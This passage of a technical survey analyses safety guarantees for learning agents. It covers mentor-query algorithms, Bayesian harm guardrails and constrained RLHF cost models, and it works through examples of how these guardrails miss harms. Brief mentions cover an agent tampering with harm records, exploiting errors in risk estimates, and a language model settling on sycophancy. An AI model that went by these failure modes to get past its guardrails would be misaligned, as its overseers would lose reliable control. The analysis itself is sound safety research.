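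*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) applies this idea to catastrophes, meaning any irreparable harm. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it throughout. The learner never observes these probabilities. Its only feedback comes from asking the mentor, who then shows what they would do. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the learner's.

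The similarity assumption is *local generalization*. If the learner faces input x and copies what the mentor would do at another input x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's action at x by at most L·‖x − x′‖. The learner doesn't need to know L.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many small sections and let the right action vary independently between sections. A learner that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but in the worst case the risks accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor would always avoid it.

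To rule out such cases, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They therefore still assume realizability, but for the mentor's behaviour instead of the cost function. This may be easier to justify if the mentor follows a written protocol.

The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action and asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions. It also asks whenever it has no answer recommending the predicted action from an input within distance ε^(1/n), where ε is now a setting of the algorithm. Leaving out logarithms and constants, it makes about Tε mistakes, each of which adds at most Lε^(1/n) to the risk. With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), the total added risk is of order

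**L·T^(−1/(2n+1)),**

and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

In a run of a million rounds with L = 1 and n = 1, this means about 100,000 queries and a bound of about 1% on the added risk. With n = 10, the learner asks in about 72% of rounds, and the bound is still 52%. Sudden changes also weaken the guarantee. The drug whose toxicity jumps requires a slope limit of L = 80, which raises the bound to 80% even with n = 1.

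This bound limits the total probability of catastrophe over the whole run, which a regret bound for rewards does not. But the limit is relative to the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe with probability 5%, an added risk of one percentage point brings the learner's total to 6%.

The 2025 paper extends the method to environments in which actions affect later states, some changes are irreversible and nobody resets the system. It still assumes local generalization. The learner's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help tends to zero.

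In such an environment, a bound on total reward does limit the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the mentor earns 1 per round and a learner that falls into a trap earns 0 forever after. If the learner has probability p of falling into the trap in the first half of a run of T rounds, its expected loss is at least pT/2. For n = 1 and a million rounds, the permitted loss is about 32,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms, so p can be at most about 6%.

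In both papers the learner aims only to match the mentor. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2019 algorithm by Kosoy can do better than a suboptimal mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The algorithm requires a finite number of states and hypotheses.

### Avoiding events that have never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes no assumption about similarity between inputs. Its agent assigns probabilities to a countable class of world-models, which must include the true one, and updates them by Bayes' rule. The agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. The mentor chooses the action instead when a randomly drawn model predicts that the mentor could do much better,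 or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The designers don't need to describe E, but checking whether it has happened must not require too much computation. The argument compares the true world-model μ with a second model μ_E that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E occurs, the data cannot distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value c_E. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore always takes μ_E into account, and under μ_E any action that causes E is worthless.

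Indistinguishable worlds were an obstacle for the earlier safe learners, but here they help, because the data can never persuade the agent to discard the harmful one. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

**(1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),**

where w(μ) is the initial probability of the true model. With w(μ) = 10⁻⁶ and c_E = 10⁻³, keeping this probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for an initial period, which can greatly increase the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

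The theorem does not cover events that have already happened, and it applies equally to beneficial events without precedent. In general, the agent also cannot be computed in practice. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The probability that it queries the mentor tends to zero, but there is no bound on how many queries it makes in a given number of rounds.

| Work | Mentor | Similarity between inputs | Abstaining action | Queries in T rounds |
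|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Policy in a countable class | No assumption | Not needed | Rate tends to zero, no finite bound |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Policy in a learnable class | Mentor's action carries over to nearby inputs | Not needed | Order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Policy in a learnable class | Mentor's action carries over to nearby inputs | Not needed | Share of rounds tends to zero |
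| Liaw and Plaut | None | Reward for committing has a limited slope | Always earns 0 | None |

In all three methods with a mentor, the mentor chooses an action instead of approving or vetoing the learner's choice. Cohen and Hutter consider this difference important because a mentor may not recognize that an unfamiliar plan leads to disaster, but may still be very unlikely to carry out such a plan, since it is too complex to stumble on by accident.

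## Bayesian bounds on harm when no hypothesis is true

Cohen and Hutter's agent assigns probabilities to many world-models and plans for the worst of the plausible ones. A guardrail can apply the same idea to actions that a separate agent proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove bounds on harm for such guardrails. They assume access to a "Bayesian oracle", an idealized device that computes exact probabilities for every hypothesis. They also assume that one of the hypotheses is true.

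### How the guardrail judges an action

Each hypothesis h describes how the world generates data and has a prior probability P₀(h). After t observations, Bayes' rule gives it a posterior probability Pₜ(h), proportional to its prior times the probability it assigned to those observations. Each hypothesis also gives a probability q_h(x) that a proposed action in context x causes harm. The guardrail should accept the action only if its true probability of harm, q_h*(x), is at most the safety threshold τ, where h* is the true hypothesis.

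Bengio and colleagues estimate the probability of harm by taking the maximum of q_h(x) over hypotheses that remain plausible. Averaging q_h(x) over the posterior can hide a serious danger. If a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 3% makes harm certain and all others rule it out, the average is 3%, and a guardrail with τ = 5% accepts the action.

**Independent observations.** Suppose the observations are independent draws from h*, the class is countable, no two hypotheses in it make identical predictions, and h* has a positive prior. A theorem by Doob then implies that the posterior of h* tends to 1. For each action, the guardrail finds the hypothesis h̃ with the largest product Pₜ(h)q_h(x). Once h* has the highest posterior,

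Pₜ(h*) q_h̃(x) ≥ Pₜ(h̃) q_h̃(x) ≥ Pₜ(h*) q_h*(x).

The left inequality holds because h* is the most probable hypothesis, and the right one because h̃ maximizes the product. Dividing by Pₜ(h*) shows that the guardrail's estimate q_h̃(x) is at least the true probability of harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed before this bound holds, so an operator cannot tell when the protection begins.

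The class has to be countable because Doob's theorem allows exceptions with a total prior probability of zero. A hypothesis with a positive prior cannot be one of these exceptions. In a continuous class, every hypothesis may have a prior of zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular one.

**Dependent observations.** An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are rarely independent. The posterior of h* may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. When the data come from h*, the quantity 1/Pₜ(h*) never rises on average. Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value to 1/k. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

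Pₜ(h*) ≥ δP₀(h*) for every t.

The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability. It keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α < δP₀(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is never dropped, and

**q_h*(x) ≤ max over kept hypotheses of q_h(x), in every round and every context.**

For example, if h* has a prior of 10% and δ is 1%, α must be below 0.001. The designer does not know which hypothesis is true and so needs a lower bound on its prior, much as SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the RKHS norm.

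The method can also cover tampering with records of harm. Suppose one hypothesis predicts actual harm and an otherwise identical one predicts *recorded* harm. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the method is therefore likely to keep both until the first false record, and the guardrail can reject the first act of tampering if the hypothesis about actual harm predicts that tampering is harmful.

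### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit in which high rewards are dangerous. It has ten actions, each with ten features equal to 0 or 1. A hidden list of zeros and ones determines which features add to an action's mean reward, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. All 1,024 possible lists are equally probable at the start. An episode lasts up to 25 rounds, but the bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a limit, roughly the average mean reward of the best action. The agent favours actions with high expected reward.

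The experiment compared both cautious guardrails over 10,000 episodes with one that used the posterior average and one that had access to the hidden list. Even the guardrail with access to the list allowed many explosions at τ = 0.1, because 25 rounds with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. With α close to 0, the guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but reward was low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

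The theorem is informative here only for very small α. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. At larger α, the estimate was at least the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

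The hidden list was always one of the 1,024 candidates, and the computer could calculate every posterior exactly. A guardrail on an advanced AI system is unlikely to have either advantage. One of the paper's co-authors agrees in a forum post, *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent*, that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

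The paper's open problems include computing the posterior, finding the most cautious plausible hypothesis quickly enough to check each action, and turning a safety rule in ordinary language into an event with a probability. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to limit excessive caution, perhaps with the help of a mentor, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a learned risk estimate. Another open problem is to find bounds that need only partial explanations, so that no single hypothesis has to describe the whole world correctly.

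### What the posterior does without the truth

When no hypothesis is true, Bayes' rule still compares the hypotheses with one another. The usual measure of how badly hypothesis h fits is its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth:

D_h = average over the true data of ln( true probability / probability under h ).

For independent observations, each new data point shifts the log odds between hypotheses a and b by D_b − D_a on average, so after t observations

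ln( Pₜ(a)/Pₜ(b) ) ≈ ln( P₀(a)/P₀(b) ) + t(D_b − D_a).

The odds therefore move exponentially fast towards the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. Berk showed in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, a misspecified posterior concentrates on the closest members of the class. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews this result and later ones by Kleijn and van der Vaart. The posterior still narrows as data accumulate, but its intervals do not contain the best-fitting value with the stated frequency, and more data generally does not fix this.

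The "closest" hypothesis is the one that is closest on average over the data seen, so a context that makes up 1% of the data gets only 1% of the weight, however dangerous it is.

### Two hypotheses and one dangerous context

Suppose two hypotheses have equal priors. The probability of harm in every context is 1% under one and 10% under the other. The true probability is 90% in one context in a hundred and 2% in the rest. The guardrail learns from a log of past actions in which both kinds of context appear at these rates.

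The overall rate of harm is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 90% = 2.88%. Each harm shifts the log odds by ln 10 ≈ 2.30 towards the 10% hypothesis, and each harmless observation shifts them by ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 0.095 towards the 1% hypothesis. The average shift is

0.9712 × 0.095 − 0.0288 × 2.30 ≈ 0.026 towards the 1% hypothesis.

After 1,000 observations, the odds in its favour are about e^26. The table leaves out random variation and shows the highest harm estimate among the hypotheses the guardrail keeps.

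| Observations | Odds for the 1% hypothesis | Highest estimate, α = 0.001 | Highest estimate, α = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 to 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 300 | 2,600 to 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 250 billion to 1 | 1% | 1% |

The estimate is too low for the dangerous context from the start, because neither hypothesis puts the chance of harm above 10%. With τ = 5%, the guardrail at first rejects every action. With α = 0.001, it drops the 10% hypothesis after about 260 observations and then accepts every action, including those with a 90% chance of harm. Making α a thousand times smaller only delays this to about 530 observations. The rule for independent data, which maximizes the product of posterior and harm, switches to the 1% hypothesis after about 90 observations.

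The log contains clear evidence of the danger. Of 1,000 observations, about ten come from the dangerous context, and nine of those are harms. Under the 10% hypothesis, nine or more harms in ten observations would happen about once in 110 million tries. These ten observations favour the 10% hypothesis by a factor of e^20.6, but the 990 ordinary ones favour the 1% hypothesis by e^46.9. A designer who tested the model's fit separately in each context would notice the problem, but Bayes' rule only compares how well the two hypotheses fit the whole log.

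Allowing every constant rate between 0 and 100% would not help. The posterior would concentrate near 2.88%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4% after 1,000 observations and 2.8% to 3.0% after 100,000. The guardrail would estimate the average almost exactly but still accept the dangerous actions.

### Posteriors that do not settle

Sometimes two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses that put the chance of heads at p and 1 − p. The log odds between them follow a random walk, so nearly all the posterior probability is on one hypothesis at some times and on the other at later times, and this switching never stops.

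Suppose heads means harm and p is 0.9. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds by nine, so with α = 10⁻⁶, seven more tails than heads is enough to drop the 90% hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 47% chance that the guardrail is excluding this hypothesis and estimating the probability of harm at 10% when it is actually 50%.

The posterior can also favour poor hypotheses when a good one is available. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which half the points lay exactly at the origin and the other half were scattered randomly around a flat line. Their models were polynomials of degree up to 50, which all assume equally strong noise everywhere. The flat line was the best predictor in the class, yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complex curves that predicted badly.

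The cause is that the posterior averages over many curves, and such an average need not resemble any one of them. Here the average assigned higher probability to the data than the best single curve did, but was worse at predicting the typical outcome. Bayes' rule favors it because updating depends only on the probability assigned to the data. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the theorems on convergence to the closest hypothesis need much stronger conditions when the model is wrong. In a similar experiment with a single large model, the posterior eventually recovered, but only after far more data than a correct model would need. They leave open how often this happens with real data.

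When an agent learns from its own actions, its behaviour affects which hypothesis fits best. Behaviour is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it is optimal under the beliefs that best fit the data it produces. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies this idea to a language model that chooses between honest and sycophantic answers. If the model's beliefs are misspecified, it may settle on sycophancy or alternate between the two, and increasing the reward for honesty does not always prevent this.

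### When a hypothesis is nearly true

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 post that the forum LessWrong rejected automatically, argues that the Bayesian harm bound gives no guarantee once the true hypothesis is missing, rather than weakening gradually. The published theorems do not cover that case, but their proof can be extended to hypotheses that are nearly true. The extension below is an inference from the same use of Ville's inequality.

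Take any hypothesis h in the class, and let Kₜ be the logarithm of the true probability of the data divided by their probability under h. Except with probability δ, the class as a whole never assigns the data more than 1/δ times their true probability. It follows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

**Pₜ(h) ≥ δP₀(h)e^(−Kₜ) for every t.**

If h never understates harm by more than ε, the true probability of harm is at most the guardrail's maximum plus ε for as long as the guardrail keeps h. For independent data, Kₜ grows by D_h per observation on average, so the guarantee lasts for roughly

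ln( δP₀(h)/α ) / D_h observations.

In the earlier example, a hypothesis that assigns harm a probability of 2% in ordinary contexts and 80% in the dangerous one has a D_h of about 0.00037. With a prior of 10%, δ = 1% and α = 10⁻⁶, the bound protects the guardrail for about 19,000 observations. After that, the hypothesis may survive much longer if no other hypothesis fits the data better, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

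A designer who knew D_h could lower α over time to compensate, just as a linear learner widens its confidence bound by the ε√t term. The guardrail would then also keep false hypotheses that fit the data about as well, and reject more actions that are safe because of them.

The post's main objection is that a designer cannot establish realizability independently of the guarantee. Verifying that the class contains an adequate model of an open-ended world would already require the assurance that the bound was meant to provide. This objection is persuasive for a general-purpose AI system but less so for a narrow one, because engineers may know from physics, independently of the guardrail, that a machine can fail in only a few ways.

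### Adding more hypotheses

If we add the true hypothesis to the two-hypothesis example with a prior of one in a million, it overtakes the 1% hypothesis after about 310 observations. About nine tenths of the evidence for it comes from the rare dangerous context. A richer class can therefore solve the problem quickly if the dangerous context has occurred and the hypotheses can distinguish it from other contexts.

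If a context has not occurred, the data cannot separate the true hypothesis from one that puts the probability of harm at 2% everywhere. With α = 0.001, the guardrail can drop the true hypothesis because of its low prior. A small enough α keeps the true hypothesis, but it also keeps similar hypotheses about every other unseen context, so the guardrail rejects nearly everything unfamiliar.

A *catch-all* hypothesis is meant to represent everything the designer failed to think of, but Bayes' rule still requires it to assign probabilities to the data. If it puts harm at 50% in every context, the guardrail with α = 0.001 drops it after about 13 observations. If the designer prevented the guardrail from dropping it, the maximum harm probability would never fall below 50%, and the guardrail would reject every action.

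A more useful catch-all estimates a separate rate of harm for each context. With a uniform prior, nine harms in ten observations of a dangerous context give an estimate of 10/12, or 83%, so the guardrail rejects further actions in that context. This works only if the log records the feature that makes the context dangerous. A partial hypothesis of the kind Kosoy uses could instead leave the rate of harm in unfamiliar contexts unspecified.

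### Learning more slowly

*Tempered* posteriors reduce the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η below 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data with a method they call SafeBayes. In their polynomial example, it selected about 0.4 and restored good predictions. It also performed almost as well as ordinary Bayes when the model was correct.

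In the two-hypothesis example, η = 0.4 multiplies every change in the log odds by 0.4, so the guardrail with α = 0.001 drops the 10% hypothesis after about 660 observations instead of 260. The posterior still concentrates on the same hypothesis, because tempering does not change which one is closest. SafeBayes would probably not choose a low η here, since it does so only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and this one concentrates quickly.

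Jewson also describes generalized posteriors that replace the likelihood with another measure of fit. Many of these reduce the influence of outliers, which could be a mistake for a harm model because the outliers may be the harms. A designer could instead give harms extra weight. In the example, counting each harm 1.4 times is just enough to make the 10% hypothesis win. With τ = 5%, the guardrail then rejects the dangerous actions, but also all the ordinary ones.

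### Fear of the unfamiliar

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious by giving it a prior that allows a large loss of −L, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected discounted average reward falls to −1 or below. For L = 100, a 2% chance of an immediate and permanent fall to −L is enough, even if every other outcome earns the maximum reward. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

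They prove that the agent's own policy never causes an event of a sufficiently simple kind before a mentor has caused one. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, theirs does not get worse as the true environment becomes more complex. However, the theory assumes that the agent's mixture of models includes the true environment. The bound on lost reward contains the term ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of that environment, so it becomes infinite if w is zero.

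Caution about new events would not fix the two-hypothesis example either. Nine harms had already occurred in the dangerous context, so another one would not be unprecedented.

### A class that contains every describable model

Later work from Bengio's group still assumes that at least one model in the class is correct, but makes the class much larger. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a neural network that estimates the probability of statements about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Its target is the posterior over causal models of any length that can be written in natural language, mathematics or computer code. They argue that every known scientific model can be expressed in these forms.

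This makes realizability more plausible, but the prior strongly favours short descriptions, so the true model may have an extremely small prior. If each extra bit halves the prior, a model that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Under the 2025 theorem with δ = 1%, α would have to be below 10⁻³⁰³. The guardrail would then keep many simple hypotheses under which an unfamiliar action is disastrous.

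The 2026 design avoids this because it does not take a maximum over hypotheses. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log odds of harm by more than a set amount. The prediction approximates the posterior average, so the protection depends on how well that average predicts harm.

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with similar loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. In one illustration, a chatbot does severe harm only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, but the example is meant to show why dangerous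 predictors should be rare.

A blind spot in the posterior could cause all 10,000 errors at once. The predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem in that case, because the probability of harm is calculated from the same posterior. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are relative to the posterior and do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. Its argument also assumes *guardrail adequacy*, meaning that a system using the exact posterior would add no more than an acceptable amount of risk over its whole deployment.

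More computing power does not remove this limit. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues that such systems could become safer as computing power grows, since their estimates can approach the true posterior without unlimited data. A better approximation helps only if the posterior itself predicts harm accurately. The 2026 paper recommends safety margins for the network's approximation error and abstention when uncertainty is large. In the two-hypothesis example, a perfect approximation has no such error and, after 1,000 observations, almost no uncertainty about which hypothesis to use, yet it reports a 1% chance of harm in the dangerous context.

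## Learned harm models for language models

The guardrails in the previous section weigh many hypotheses about harm. Researchers who train a language model to respect a harm limit usually use a simpler harm model, called a *cost model*, which is a single neural network that gives each response a harm score. They train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train the language model. The policy is now the language model, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. The true cost of a response is c(x, y), and the cost model predicts Ĉ(x, y).

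### From human judgments to a limit on predicted cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences between responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a harm constraint to this training. The procedure has three steps.

1. **Collect judgments.** Crowdworkers check each response against 14 listed categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They also rank responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

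2. **Fit the models.** A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings and a cost model from the harmlessness rankings. Both assume the *Bradley–Terry* formula, in which the chance that a person judges y more harmful than y′ is

 σ(Ĉ(x, y) − Ĉ(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

 The safety labels enter through extra terms that push Ĉ above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones.

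3. **Train the policy.** The language model maximizes average predicted reward while its average predicted cost stays below a limit. An adjustable price on cost enforces the limit, as in the algorithm of Tian and colleagues.

Dai and colleagues wanted Ĉ ≤ 0 for every response, but limited only its average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible responses. As with the expected-cost constraint for bandits, a policy can meet this limit while some of its responses far exceed it.

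The method worked well on the harms it targeted. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08%.

### Successors with stricter tests

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate policy on the rest, against a deliberately strict limit. It then scores the candidate's responses to m reserved prompts and releases the policy only if

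average score + t·s/√m ≤ τ,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe by definition. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies the limit on expected *predicted* cost. It assumes that the average score is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts.

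The true cost function does not appear in this theorem. If the cost model understates the cost of the policy's responses by 0.3 on average, their true expected cost can reach τ + 0.3. Testing on reserved prompts does not correct this error, because training and testing use the same cost model. In 30 runs with δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe policy, but the experiments also used the cost model to determine which policies were unsafe.

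People could label the reserved responses instead. If they find no harm in 300 randomly drawn responses, the policy's rate of recognizable harm is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the model class. Establishing a rate below one in a million would take about three million labels.

Other successors change the constraint or the stage at which it applies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, argue that a limit on average cost misses rare catastrophes. They aim for a policy that is no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost level. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text. These methods control the distribution or the use of predicted costs more carefully, but none of them guards against a harm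 that the cost model cannot recognize.

### Where realizability enters

Some cost and reward models are linear functions of features taken from a frozen language model. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fits reward models of this kind to 3,072 features. With that many features, the √d amplification from the linear case is large. Even with a near-optimal choice of training examples, the bound on the prediction error is ε(1 + √(2d)), or about 79ε, where ε is the misspecification level. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound allows an error of 0.79.

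A missing feature can also reverse a ranking. Lee and colleagues construct an example with rewards, which is easy to restate with costs. Half the prompts concern a dangerous topic, which adds 0.75 to the cost of any response. A plain answer always costs 0.125 more than an answer with a warning. In the training data, three quarters of the answers on the dangerous topic carry a warning, but only a quarter of those on the harmless topic do. The model class contains two functions, and neither uses the topic:

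| | Plain answer | Answer with warning | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 0.125 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Reversed ranking | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 0.11 |

Warnings appear mostly in answers about dangerous topics, so the model fits the data better when it ranks answers with warnings as more harmful than answers without them. A policy that minimizes predicted harm therefore drops the warnings. This mistake becomes more likely with more data, and its probability is already above 99.9% with 100 training prompts. Fitting the difference in harm between two answers to the same prompt avoids the problem, because the topic's effect cancels.

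Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in cost, so adding 5 to the cost of every response leaves them unchanged. Dai and colleagues use safety labels to fix the zero point, but HC-RLHF omits the label terms and fits only comparisons, while still using thresholds such as τ = 0. Its preference data therefore do not determine where zero lies, and a policy could pass the safety test even though its responses are harmful on average.

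**The link between preferences and cost.** The Bradley–Terry formula may also be wrong. Suppose crowdworkers answer at random 10% of the time and follow the formula otherwise. However much worse one response is, they pick it as the more harmful one at most 95% of the time. A cost model fitted to many such comparisons of two responses will estimate that their costs differ by at most ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. A true difference of 5 shrinks to 2.8, and a true difference of 50 to 2.9, so the model scores a catastrophic response as hardly worse than a bad one. Real crowdworkers often disagree; those who worked for Dai and colleagues agreed with each other on safety 66.5% of the time.

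If a response causes a harm outside the 14 categories, a crowdworker who follows the instructions labels it safe, and the label terms then push its predicted cost down. A larger network cannot correct this, because the network is already learning the labels accurately and the labels leave out the harm. The gap between true and predicted cost on such a response can be as large as the harm.

### What the recent theorems bound

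Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, analyse an objective close to the one in RLHF. The learner maximizes the average of

R*(x, y) − (1/η) ln( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ),

where R* is the true reward, between 0 and 1. The second term penalizes departures from a reference policy π_ref, and a larger η weakens the penalty. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(ηR*(x, y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

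They assume a finite model class with N_R functions, light-tailed noise and a known misspecification level, which they call ζ. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret over T rounds is then at most of order

**η[ D log(N_R T/δ) + Tζ² ],**

where D measures the complexity of the class. The error enters as ζ² because the penalty makes the objective curved near its maximum, so a small mistake in the policy costs little. With η = 10, ζ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the error term is about 1,000, ignoring constants. The corresponding term ε√d T for a linear bandit with 100 features is 100,000.

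This theorem bounds regret, including the penalty, rather than harm. But the form of the policy does imply a limit on harm, although Hong and colleagues do not state it. Their algorithm keeps its reward estimates between 0 and 1, so

π(y|x) ≤ e^η π_ref(y|x) for every response.

The probability of a harmful response is at most e^η times its probability under the reference policy, however wrong the reward model is. This factor is 7.4 for η = 2 and about 22,000 for η = 10. If the reference policy produces a particular harm once in a million responses, the bounds on its probability are 0.0007% and 2.2%.

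**A lower bound without realizability.** Lee and colleagues study learners that receive a fixed set of N observations. Let v be the smallest mean squared error that any function in the model class achieves on the training distribution. Let C be a coverage coefficient, which is 100 if each response that a greedy policy might choose has a 1% chance of appearing in the data. For any learner, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least

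(1/48) ( √(Cv) + R_max √(C log₂|F|/N) ),

where R_max is the largest reward and |F| the number of functions in the class. The result requires v ≤ R_max²/(32C) and N ≥ C log₂|F|. More data reduces only the term with N, although the number of prompts on which the class is wrong may have to grow with N.

The √(Cv) arises because errors on rare responses add little to an average. If a response makes up 1% of the data, an error of 0.1 on it adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. But if a policy gives only this response, the error is 0.1 every time.

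Their theorem concerns reward, but the same reasoning gives an upper bound on harm. Let v now be the cost model's own mean squared error on responses from the reference policy, and C the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

**true expected cost ≤ predicted expected cost + √(Cv).**

This inference does not require realizability or ε. The designer could estimate v by having people measure the cost of a random sample of responses. For the policies of Hong and colleagues, C is at most e^η, so with η = 2 and a typical error √v of 0.05, the allowance is 0.14. At η = 10 it is 7.4, which is too large to be useful when costs lie between 0 and 1. If a policy always gives the same 200-token response, and each token has probability one half under the reference policy, C is about 10⁶⁰. The bound is therefore useful only while the trained model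 stays close to its reference.

**Safe exploration from human feedback.** Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dispense with the cost model altogether. They require every policy that runs during training to satisfy the harm limits, including policies that the algorithm tries only to gather information. Each update has three parts:

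1. Several judges decide whether each of the current policy's responses is acceptable. The algorithm converts the share of positive verdicts into an estimate of the policy's safety margin and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in random directions, and judges compare the new responses with the old ones. This shows which changes improve helpfulness or harmlessness.
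3. The algorithm moves towards higher reward, with a penalty that grows steeply as the margin shrinks. It limits the step so that no margin loses more than half its value.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates, every policy stays within the limits on expected harm. It assumes a known formula linking verdicts to harm, a known safe starting policy, the ability to rerun a prompt with the same random seed, and a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters. Near a limit, some direction must also improve all the nearly violated constraints at once.

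This is the closest of these results to a bound on true harm, because it uses no model class for cost that could be wrong. It still bounds harm only as the judges perceive it. If they overlook a harm, the estimated margin is too large. The number of judgments needed grows in proportion to 1/a⁸ + d⁵/a⁷ for accuracy a and d trainable parameters. For d = 8 and a = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10¹¹, ignoring constants and logarithms.

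Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model with three billion parameters, training only eight added parameters. None of the method's policies crossed the limit, while 43.5% of the policies from a standard constrained method did. The standard method scored higher on helpfulness, 2.94 against 2.74. With their settings, one run uses roughly 157 million judgments. They simulated the judges using the cost model of Dai and colleagues and the link formula that the theorem assumes, so the experiment could not reveal errors in the cost model or the formula.

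**Safety relative to a trusted baseline.** In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) use only comparisons between responses. They show that the safety test of Kazerouni and colleagues, applied unchanged, can lead to regret proportional to T because comparisons never reveal how good a response is in absolute terms. They instead score each response by its chance of beating the best one available, and require the total score to stay above a set fraction of what a trusted baseline would have scored.

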